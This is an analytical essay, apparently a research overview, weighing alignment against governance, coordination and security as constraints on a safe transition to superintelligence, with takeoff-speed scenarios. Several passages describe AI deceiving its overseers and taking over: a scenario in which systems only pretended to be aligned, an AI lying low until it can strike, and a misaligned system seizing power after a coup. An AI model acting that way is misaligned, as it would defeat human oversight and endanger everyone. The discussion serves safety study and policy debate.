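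Yudkowsky makes the best-known case that alignment is necessary, but he denies that money can do much to achieve it. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that a billion dollars spent on the field would produce "mostly noise", because researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and neither they nor their funders can tell real progress from fake.

Others were more hopeful because they thought nobody had made a serious attempt at alignment. A rough count from around 2023 put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 300, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and much of the safety work was either abstract theory or techniques likely to fail on superhuman systems. These optimists saw the lack of progress as weak evidence that progress was impossible, and thought an effort on the scale of the Covid vaccine programmes might succeed. A commenter on MIRI's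 2024 strategy update guesses that only ten to twenty people have ever formed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them share the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. The remedy would be more people thinking independently, which more money for existing research programmes would not necessarily produce.

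Someone who accepts the rest of this argument can reach the opposite conclusion if they think alignment is intractable. If alignment is necessary but out of reach, the sensible response is to prevent anyone from building AI that needs it. In its update, MIRI still expects a misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction, but it ranks policy and public communication above research because it thinks the alignment field is very unlikely to make progress quickly enough. Soares and Yudkowsky go further. They believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. One commenter on the update says they support government intervention because they expect that nobody will solve alignment in time.

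### Does success elsewhere help?

The remaining premise is that progress on governance, security or coordination doesn't change how hard alignment is. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, questioned this in its founding announcement. The group sees an alignment problem at every boundary between systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or AI companies and governments. Most researchers study one boundary and treat the others as separate or nearly separate, but the group doubts that they are.

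Yudkowsky replied that the boundary between developers and their AI is far harder and more lethal than any other. Stopping an employee from selling the code to China is a horrible problem too, he wrote, but solving it takes none of the skills needed to build an AI that doesn't destroy the world. He argued that the other problems are popular because nobody knows how to make progress on the technical one. People therefore work on "something that looks less unsolvable", such as writing papers about AI governance, and then draw a neat graph that makes their work look relevant to alignment.

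This may accurately describe people's motives, but it does not show that they chose badly, since an easier problem is, other things being equal, a better place to put effort. The complaint is justified only if solving the easier problem achieves nothing until someone solves alignment. Yudkowsky thinks it achieves little, though he grants that good governance could leave the world better placed to use a technical miracle if one arrived.

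His point about skills can be right even if the premise is false. Diplomats who know nothing about neural networks could still negotiate a treaty that gives researchers another ten years. In the example with three ten-year advances, if superintelligence is 25 years away, doubling the number of researchers changes nothing, but a five-year delay leaves enough time for all three. Yudkowsky says the field lacks time and retries. MIRI has become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding unless policy gives the field more time, which implies that success in other areas makes alignment easier.

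This is the weakest of the four premises. Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot recognise progress could partly support it, because researchers who can't tell good work from bad might waste an extra decade as they wasted the last one. But then they would waste extra money too, so the case for funding alignment first would fail along with the case for buying time.

### What cannot wait for an aligned superintelligence

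MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people can leave every problem except alignment to an aligned superintelligence. They agree that some problems can be left to it. Searching by hand for new drugs has little point if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technologies that reshape human preferences, because these will probably arrive late. But they argue that other problems will arise before superintelligence can help, or have solutions that are available only for a limited time.

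A seizure of power is the most serious early problem. People who already command an army or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of an AI takeover, because people who start out with power and have AI's help could surely take over more easily than AI could alone. If they succeed, nobody else will be able to use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because they will control it.

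Other opportunities close while people wait. Countries are already settling norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much as long as people do the negotiating. Presidents and chief executives typically serve for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have been chosen well before.

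Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows which country will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of being first and so of controlling everything. A guaranteed 20% share gives it the same amount on average and removes the risk of ending up with nothing. A fifth of a vastly richer world would be plenty, so the guarantee is the better deal. The United States and China might therefore agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

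The winner may also have no reason to keep its word. An agreement made beforehand helps only if something binds the winner afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging. They suggest that AI could help. If countries could verify that each other's systems follow a published specification of their behavior, they would have a better idea of what they were agreeing to live with. But telling whether a system behaves as its designers intend is part of technical alignment. An agreement that has to come before superintelligence may therefore depend on alignment research that also comes before it, which partly supports the case for putting alignment first.

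Even when a superintelligence could solve a problem, somebody has to ask it and then take its advice. Rules on procurement and data privacy could keep officials from using the best systems at critical moments. Politicians already pass over impartial experts in favour of advisers they know, trust and agree with, and might prefer an AI that flatters them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that work done now could bring useful advice forward by a few months, which might matter a great deal if each year brings a decade's worth of change. Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a true superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions.

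One reader objected that the paper assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. This is a fair point about the odds, but it doesn't support the view that alignment is the one constraint, because anyone who plans to hand the remaining problems to an aligned superintelligence makes the same assumption.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show that an aligned superintelligence would come too late for some problems, but they do not estimate how likely those problems are to ruin the future or how much preparation would help. A person could accept every example and still put s, the chance that the rest goes well once alignment is solved, at 0.9.

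### Locked-in values or a master

In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Michael Dickens (2026) raises an objection that would apply even if an aligned superintelligence arrived in time. Dickens lists problems that would remain, including misuse, coups, the welfare of animals and AI systems, the gradual loss of human influence, and moral error. An aligned superintelligence would be one of two kinds, and Dickens argues that neither can be trusted to solve these problems.

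A superintelligence might have values that nobody can change. In that case people have to get those values right before they switch it on. They cannot leave moral questions for it to settle later, because its answers will follow from the values it was given.

The superintelligence might instead be corrigible, meaning that it does what its masters say and lets them change its goals. Humanity could then take its time working out what it wants, with the superintelligence's help. But the first person to gain access could use it to take over the world, and if everyone had access, some people would use it to do enormous harm. To prevent both, people would have to solve the concentration of power and misuse before the superintelligence existed. Dickens uses the dilemma to argue for a global pause.

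One commenter replied that there is a third kind. A superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs and other atrocities, but let society, and no individual, change its values through a legitimate process that many parties have to approve. Dickens answered that the refusal would itself be a locked-in value. Nobody knows how to write "don't let people grab power, but accept correction in every other way" into a machine, and a small mistake in the part that can't be changed would be permanent.

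The commenter's proposal seems to be the best way out of the dilemma, but it does not make alignment sufficient. The AI needs a legitimate process to defer to, and building one is a job for governments, not machine-learning researchers. Legitimate authorities also disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, who then orders something that might be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

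Another commenter thought Dickens had mistaken a political problem for a philosophical one. The commenter argued that a corrigible superintelligence would soon give way to one that acts on its own, since a system that has to keep checking with its owner would lose to one that doesn't. Rival systems would either fight until one dominated or bargain and merge their goals. The resulting system would be aligned with some person or group, meaning it would do what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought it over. If that person were you and you cared about animals, the AI would too. If you thought it wrong for one person to hold all the power, it would divide power in whatever way you would find fairest. Every problem on Dickens's list would be solved from your point of view. The remaining problem would be getting the right people into the room when the AI is first turned on,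 which the commenter calls an ordinary power struggle with very high stakes.

Dickens found the steps reasonable but the conclusion grim, arguing that power-hungry people win struggles for absolute power and that good people would have "basically zero chance" of beating them. The commenter claimed only that winning such a struggle involves no conceptual mystery, much like getting a particular candidate elected president, not that it would be easy. A third participant disputed even that, arguing that a system could be superhuman at science but bad at philosophy, and so might misjudge what its owner would want on reflection.

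If the second commenter is right, alignment solves everything for whoever controls the AI. The outcome for everyone else depends on who that is, and therefore on governance, security and coordination. Calling this ordinary politics describes the kind of work needed but doesn't justify postponing it, because the struggle over who controls the AI would be settled by the time it was running.

### What argument alone can settle

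The premises of the alignment-first case use the word "alignment" in different senses. When Yudkowsky calls alignment necessary, he sets a very low bar. He would accept an AI that carries out one pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. An AI that barely cleared this bar would be no use for settling who should govern or how to treat digital minds. An AI that solves everything on Dickens's list has to grasp what its owner would want after ideal reflection, and is far harder to build. The low bar raises a, the chance of success at alignment, and lowers s, while the high bar does the reverse. Anyone who takes a from the low bar and s from the high bar will overrate what alignment research can achieve.

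Reasoning can also refute the claim that aligned superintelligence makes all other preparation pointless, since a single problem that arrives earlier is a counterexample. But it can't show how much that preparation is worth. Two people could accept everything MacAskill, Moorhouse and Dickens say and both give alignment a 30% chance of success, yet one might think the rest would go well in 95% of the worlds where alignment succeeds, and the other in 40%. For the first, adding a percentage point to the chance of alignment is worth about three times as much as adding one to the chance that everything else goes well. For the second, it is worth only a third more, and a modest difference in how hard each point is to gain would reverse the order. They disagree about matters of fact: how likely somebody is to seize power with obedient AI, whether governments can hold to an agreement, and how much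 another hundred researchers would achieve.

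## How takeoff speed and the number of leading developers bear on the choice

The case for putting alignment first is strongest if takeoff is so fast that one developer ends up with all the power. If takeoff is slower, or several developers stay close together, the other conditions matter more.

### A sudden jump

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of a sudden jump in AI abilities. At some point an AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and from then on its abilities may grow explosively. A project that gets there months before its rivals could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the world. It could then stop anyone else from catching up. The first system's values would determine what followed, and if they turned out to be wrong, nobody would be strong enough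 to correct them and try again.

Each step in this chain makes some other condition irrelevant. A jump that takes three weeks leaves no time to pass and enforce a law, so governance can't respond. Once one project has a decisive advantage, there are no rivals left to coordinate with, and it no longer matters whether other developers adopt an alignment method. Security matters less too, because someone who stole last month's model couldn't compete with the leader. Without trial and error, the ability to recover from disasters doesn't help either. The remaining questions are whether the first system is aligned and, if it follows orders, who gives them.

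But these conditions become irrelevant only after the jump begins. A spy who copies the weights a week earlier could change who wins. Competition also affects how careful the winner is. Hogarth's *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* describes a cautious method in which machines already known to be safe build a slightly smarter one, check its values, and repeat. Bostrom warns that the winner of an arms race is unlikely to have worked this way. So even in his account, coordination before the jump affects the odds of alignment.

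People disagree about whether a jump would lead to a decisive advantage. Bostrom thinks the leading project will probably gain one "even if the takeoff is not fast". Paul Christiano disagreed in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce ten trillion dollars' worth of output, still a modest fraction of the world's total. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing everyone else's.

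He did accept that a very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. For example, if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company that had held 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90%. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

TheAI capability advantage a developer gets from a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every month, a developer three months ahead has AI eight times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every year, the same lead makes its AI only 19% more capable. A fast takeoff can therefore leave one developer far ahead of several rivals that had been close behind.

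### A gradual takeoff

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that an incredibly intelligent AI will probably come after a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed.

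Yudkowsky rejects the second step. He argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact, because abilities often matter only past some threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to lie low until it can hide everything and strike. He also points to chimpanzees, which have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but never came close to reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that AI developers select for usefulness and evolution didn't, so AI's progress in usefulness should be smoother. Yudkowsky replies that a few genetic changes still produced a huge leap in generality, so AI developers could stumble on a similar one.

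If Christiano is right, people get a chance to learn from mistakes. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, says that gradual progress would probably expose mild versions of safety problems before extreme ones. AI systems in use across the economy would fail in ways that didn't destroy the world, and developers would notice. Institutions would also have time to prepare, though he concedes, citing climate change, that they may use it badly.

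Takeoff speed also affects how much an extra alignment researcher achieves. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people already worried about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems cause alignment problems that companies want to fix for commercial reasons. Companies will, for instance, use their current models to help evaluate new ones without being urged to. Researchers worried about catastrophe should then look for the parts of the problem that industry will neglect. Alignment could be just as necessary in both cases, but an extra researcher would add less in a slow takeoff.

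More time also brings more risk, because rivals can catch up, thieves can try again, and companies can keep cutting corners. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* considers what happens if today's AI has longer to spread before an intelligence explosion. Governments could use it to make better decisions and biologists could use it to strengthen defences, but more people could use it to make bioweapons. The essay concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

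AI progress can be gradual and still fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. That might be enough time to fix a faulty training method, but probably not to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

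### Four combinations

Speed and polarity together give four cases, and the binding constraint is different in each.

| | One clear leader | Several close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: days to months** | Alignment of the first system, because nobody gets a second try | Coordination before takeoff, because any developer that pauses may lose everything |
| **Slow: years to decades** | Governance of the leader, because somebody must be able to make it correct its mistakes | Adoption by every developer, because one careless developer can undo the others' work |

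Bostrom's case is a fast takeoff with one leader. With several rivals, even a good alignment method may go unused. If the method adds 10% to a year's work, it delays a developer by about five weeks. A developer with a three-month lead would still be ahead after that delay, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind. Rivals may also attack each other. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider striking American data centres rather than accept defeat, while the United States would be tempted to use its advantage as soon as it had one.

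A slow takeoff with one leader allows the most caution, because the leader can delay without losing ground to a rival. Pollock's *Superintelligence* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which he argues that a single world power that took existential risk seriously could go slowly and look carefully before each step. But a less wise leader could ignore every warning, and nobody outside could make it stop. Governance is therefore the bottleneck in this case, even though there is plenty of time to improve the AI.

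In a slow takeoff with several rivals, companies do much of the alignment research themselves, and the danger comes mainly from developers that don't use it. Security matters almost as much as adoption, because a thief who steals a well-aligned model can train the alignment out of it. This case is closest to the many-conditions model.

Nobody knows which case will occur, so a funder has to weigh them. Suppose only two are possible. In a fast takeoff with one leader, the transition is safe 90% of the time if the first system is aligned. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of a safe transition by 0.9 points, while raising the chance of adoption by other developers has no effect. In a slow takeoff with several rivals, a safe transition requires alignment, adoption, coordination and security, with independent chances of 80%, 50%, 60% and 60%. One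 more point on alignment then raises the chance of a safe transition by 0.18 points, and one more point on adoption raises it by 0.29.

With these numbers, alignment should come first for anyone who gives the fast case more than an 11% chance, so Bostrom's scenario can determine the choice even for someone who thinks it unlikely. If the same effort gains only half as many points on alignment in the fast case, perhaps because researchers can't test their methods on anything similar, the threshold rises to 19%. The inputs are invented, but they show that the choice depends on more than which kind of takeoff is most likely.

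### Scenarios built on the same two variables

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also starts from speed and the number of leaders. Three of the scenarios end badly in ways that fit the table fairly well. In "Plateau", progress is gradual and many developers compete. A research group removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and hackers use the unprotected model to attack companies and local governments. In "Big AI", a few American firms become so dominant that they can threaten to withdraw from Europe when regulators press them. In "Arms race", the United States and China agree to pause some military AI programmes but can't verify that the other side is complying.

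"Take-off" fits this pattern less well. An American and a Chinese company race to automate AI research, and the same race has two possible endings. In one, AI systems keep acting broadly in line with human welfare. In the other, they turn out to have only pretended to be aligned, and take over. Alignment therefore decides the outcome even though there are several rivals. Coordination still matters, since executives dismiss researchers who suspect deception and the government ignores a rival company's plea to slow down. But the better ending shows that people could survive a reckless race if alignment turned out to be easy.

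The comparison is limited because the think tank and Christiano use "gradual" differently. In the think tank's gradual scenarios, progress levels off and AI remains a set of narrower tools, whereas Christiano's gradual takeoff continues to superintelligence. The think tank's fast "Take-off" scenario lasts several years, so it would count as slow in the table above.

Some of the agreement also comes from the way the scenarios were built. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which give 512 combinations of answers. Its researchers discarded the combinations they found implausible or less relevant to policy. They assumed that if AI doesn't automate AI research, misalignment is less dangerous and there would be no arms race, so the scenarios can't confirm either assumption.

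### Why speed also raises the value of preparation

A fast takeoff would leave institutions no time to react, which could be as much a reason to work on them now as a reason to give up on them. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, governments in a ten-year takeoff can begin after the first serious warning, but in a three-month takeoff they will have only the treaties they have already signed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for preparing early on several fronts.

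A fast takeoff leaves little time for alignment research, just as it does for other preparation, so it raises the value of early work of every kind. The case for favouring alignment over the rest depends on the further claim that one developer gets so far ahead that its rivals stop mattering. Someone who expects a fast takeoff among close rivals has good reason to work on both alignment and coordination before it starts.

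Early preparation is harder if takeoff will be fast, because there may be less visible danger to persuade people with. Yudkowsky doubts that visible danger would persuade them anyway. He says that even during the Covid pandemic, governments kept vaccine approval at its usual slow pace and didn't rush to build more factories.

Preparation could also change the speed itself. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a report published that July proposes that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Suppose the chance of a safe transition is 0.2 in a fast takeoff and 0.4 in a slow one. If such an agreement, which is broad work, made a slow takeoff ten percentage points more likely, it would raise the overall chance by two points, even if it did not improve the odds within either kind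 of takeoff.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Several developers were close together in late 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead, and these scores don't suggest a lead of that size.

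Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so anyone can download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some measures. On a general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to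 six months on public ones but eight to ten on those with private data.

In a slow takeoff, these gaps are short. A lag of 93 days is about 6% of a four-year takeoff, and dangerous abilities would reach anyone with enough computing power within months of their first release. Defenders would have about half a year to prepare for each new level of hacking ability. But in a six-week takeoff, a developer with a 93-day lead would finish before its rival began. Alexander argues that open models would then lag too far behind to act as a check on the leaders. These figures describe several close rivals, but we can't conclude from them that the rivals will stay close. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

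AI's growing role in AI research bears more directly on takeoff speed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is strong evidence that AI can quickly take over research work, the first step in Bostrom's chain.

It is weaker evidence that research is speeding up as quickly. If Claude's 26% took no time and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's share would have to reach two thirds to triple the speed, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would thus come late, so a modest speed-up now could be followed by a sudden one. But the last few tasks might be the hardest to hand over, and experiments would still need computing power however fast the AI could think.

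A jump could also begin without changing the lag in days. If progress accelerated, Kimi's successors could stay three months behind while the gap in ability grew, because the leaders would achieve more in those three months. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 368 to 337 on the index that Raschka used. If AI-led research is producing a jump, that lead should grow.

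## The argument that several conditions must all hold

Some of the people who think alignment is hardest, including MIRI's Nate Soares, also think that many other things have to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022), he puts the chance that AGI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival is a narrow target, though some readers had supposed he saw catastrophe that way.

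### What Soares thinks has to go right

Soares calls his list a toy model and doesn't claim it is complete. Its roughly sixteen entries cover the state of the world, the technical problem, and the conduct of the organisations that build AGI.

There must be some way to use early AGI, at a level of ability that people can align, to stop anyone else from destroying everything. A leading organisation must know of such a plan and accept it. It also needs time to build, align and deploy the system, which probably means either that nobody else can build AGI for several years or that everyone who can is cautious and friendly. Governments must not take ill-considered actions that stop the plan from working.

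On the technical side, people who see alignment as their job must have a central influence on AGI development. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on those problems productively. Either the research must be easy to divide among many people, with few sequential steps, or the researchers need a lot of time. They must also do much of the work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

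The team that gets AGI first has to care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares excludes anyone who thinks raising the AGI with kindness is enough. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, even when experts disagree and deadlines are close. Someone on the team has to notice the warning signs, and may need to be highly respected for others to listen. The team must not split into rival groups that take the technology with them. It must also keep the technology and the insights behind it secret, because a longer lead might give it three years to work on alignment instead of six months.

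Soares leaves out misuse. He expects that anyone who had cleared all these hurdles would behave fairly reasonably afterwards.

His title calls ruin disjunctive, meaning that it follows if any one of the conditions for success fails. If there were sixteen independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 19% of the time, leaving an 81% chance of ruin. At 87% each, the chance of ruin would be close to Soares's 90%. He did not calculate his figure this way, but the example shows that someone can be fairly hopeful about each condition and still expect ruin.

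A commenter on the post pointed out that Soares assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected people for science, and that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger presents this as a strong hint about science, not a proof, because Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratory. The premise is important to the many-conditions model because, if people could defeat or contain a rogue system, they might be able to repair the damage from failing a condition, and that condition would no longer be strictly necessary.

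### Races between developers whose AI obeys

Nearly everything on Soares's list concerns getting an aligned system built and used. Other writers start by assuming that this has happened. The aligned systems Boaz Barak imagines in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) follow the intent of their instructions as well as the words, however intelligent they become, and report accurately on their reasoning and actions whenever anyone asks. They need not love humanity, and they could carry out harmful orders. Barak compares this kind of alignment to encryption, which cryptography has solved in the sense that a longer key makes an attacker's chance of success exponentially smaller. Hackers still break into computers, partly because programmers make mistakes and partly because it is hard even to specify what a secure system is.

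Solving alignment would not make developers careful. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes safety from extinction as a common good and the risk of extinction as an externality, meaning it falls mostly on people who had no say. He imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 deaths on average, but the developer's own risk of dying is about that of a long car journey. If developers deployed a million such systems, the chance that at least one would kill everyone would be about 63%.

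One reply is that a developer dies along with everyone else if its AI escapes, so it has every reason to apply a working alignment method. This is convincing when the danger is large and obvious, but not when the risk is one in a million. It also doesn't cover harms that spare the developer, such as those from a system that does what its owner wants at other people's expense.

Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and be sure of an aligned system. Developers also have to spend time and resources checking whether a system is safe and keeping people involved in decisions. Colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and agree on what to do next, while an AI that acts on its own results takes milliseconds. Even an obedient AI would face this delay, since people still have to decide what to ask for.

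Arms races between states raise the same problem. Barak points out that when a country develops an offensive use of AI, its rivals become more likely to develop it too, either because details leak or because they now know it can be done. This could lead to war even if every weapon did exactly what its own side ordered.

But less competition would also have a drawback. A company far ahead of its rivals would be tempted to keep its best models to itself and use them only to build the next ones, so it would miss the unexpected problems that outsiders discover by using a model. Two evenly matched companies both have a reason to release their models, because the one that does gains customers.

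### Seizing power with obedient systems

Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. If a government treats the people it recruits its security forces from too badly, those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. AI systems that do the same work would remove both restraints.

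Barak names three people whose disobedience mattered. Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance, Mark Felt was the secret source for the Watergate story, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a missile warning as a false alarm. The AI systems he expects governments to deploy would do none of these things, and the more reliably they obey, the fewer people a would-be dictator has to persuade.

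In his 2026 essay on how the transition could fail, Barak argues against relying on an AI's good character to make it refuse to help with a power grab. An AI that works in a classified facility can't go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it often wouldn't know that it was helping with one. He also thinks it undemocratic for a company to decide when its AI should leak state secrets. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and other overseers. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents, and its owners can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could show the monitor secrets that it would never show a human inspector.

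This remedy requires alignment, because nobody should rely on an AI monitor that might lie. It also requires overseers to have access to the AI and the legal power to use it, and Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive.

A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In a comment under *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a reader argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have other people monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If the reader is right, preventing coups also reduces the danger from misalignment, and the two conditions are less separate than they appear in most lists.

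### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody seizes power and no AI rebels. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people control them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence keeps institutions responsive more than voting does, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

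AI could end institutions' dependence on people through a series of individually reasonable decisions. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A state that keeps human administrators falls behind its rivals. Young people stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing human workers even more attractive. Each AI does what its owner asks, but together these decisions leave institutions with no need for most people. At first the public might grow richer while losing influence. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, leaving people short of necessities even as the economy booms.

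Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Governments that tax their citizens depend on those citizens' work and cooperation. A government that instead hands out wealth produced by AI has little reason to listen to its citizens, who now depend on it. The paper's main historical evidence is rentier states, such as countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public.

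Oil states are evidence for the mechanism but not for the extreme outcome, because even they need people to staff the police and the ministries. The scenario also depends on continued advances in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stalled, or governments halted it, while firms still needed many workers, much of the dependence on people would remain.

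Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The first conclusion follows from the mechanism if "aligned" means obedient. Systems that cared about human influence for its own sake might warn people or decline to help, but they would be aligned in the wide sense, which is harder to achieve.

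### Misuse

An obedient AI also obeys criminals. Barak thinks the world could cope with the misuse of some systems if most of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible people and defenders prepare before attackers get the same abilities. He is fairly optimistic about defending against hacking, because AI can fix bugs cheaply and monitor a small hospital's network around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers also need materials and equipment to make them, but freely downloadable models keep improving, so refusing to answer dangerous questions only gives defenders time to build other defences. Misuse therefore looks like a matter of degree, and a world that prevents most of it and withstands the rest could still be safe.

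Krueger uses a thought experiment to connect misuse to the seizure of power. If everyone woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and institutions that nobody had been clever enough to exploit before. Aligning AI with its users resembles this situation, while aligning it with its developer is more like only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up a million times smarter. This leaves much the same dilemma as Dickens's corrigible superintelligence. Krueger allows that society might adapt its norms if the change were smooth enough.

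### Casper's case for lasting institutions

Stephen Casper argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe comes from system-wide effects and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects the second condition to fail. If humanity survives powerful AI, he expects the technology to spread, as nuclear weapons did, rather than be monopolised by one coalition. Once it has spread, he argues, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

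His main example of solved alignment is nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users intend. Reactors produce electricity and bombs destroy cities, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He would therefore put building government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness at the centre of AI safety. He expects this work to go on indefinitely, with no moment after which the world is safe.

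Casper also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of the time, judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters. A commenter who works on alignment objected that this is no reason to stop developing better practices, and cited researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, who work on dangerous viruses under weak precautions. Their conduct doesn't make inventing high-containment laboratories a waste of time, since some people have to invent the precautions and others have to get them used. Casper's reasoning also depends on adequate practices existing. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even the most careful developer could cause a catastrophe.

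When pressed, Casper said that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment, which is where he differs most from the alignment-first side. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) why current models could give a misleading impression. A language model learns mainly by imitating human-written text, and people who act kindly usually mean it. Byrnes expects more powerful systems to learn mainly from rewards for success, as a chess program does. Such a system would have no built-in reason to care about people, and it could act nicely because that is useful until it has a chance to betray them. If Byrnes is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about whether alignment will still be the bottleneck later.

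Another commenter objected to the word "never-ending". Like the sceptic MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined, the commenter expects far smarter AI to remove most of today's institutional difficulties, so the struggle would last a few decades at most. This is less plausible where people want incompatible things, because smarter AI can help each side pursue its own goals.

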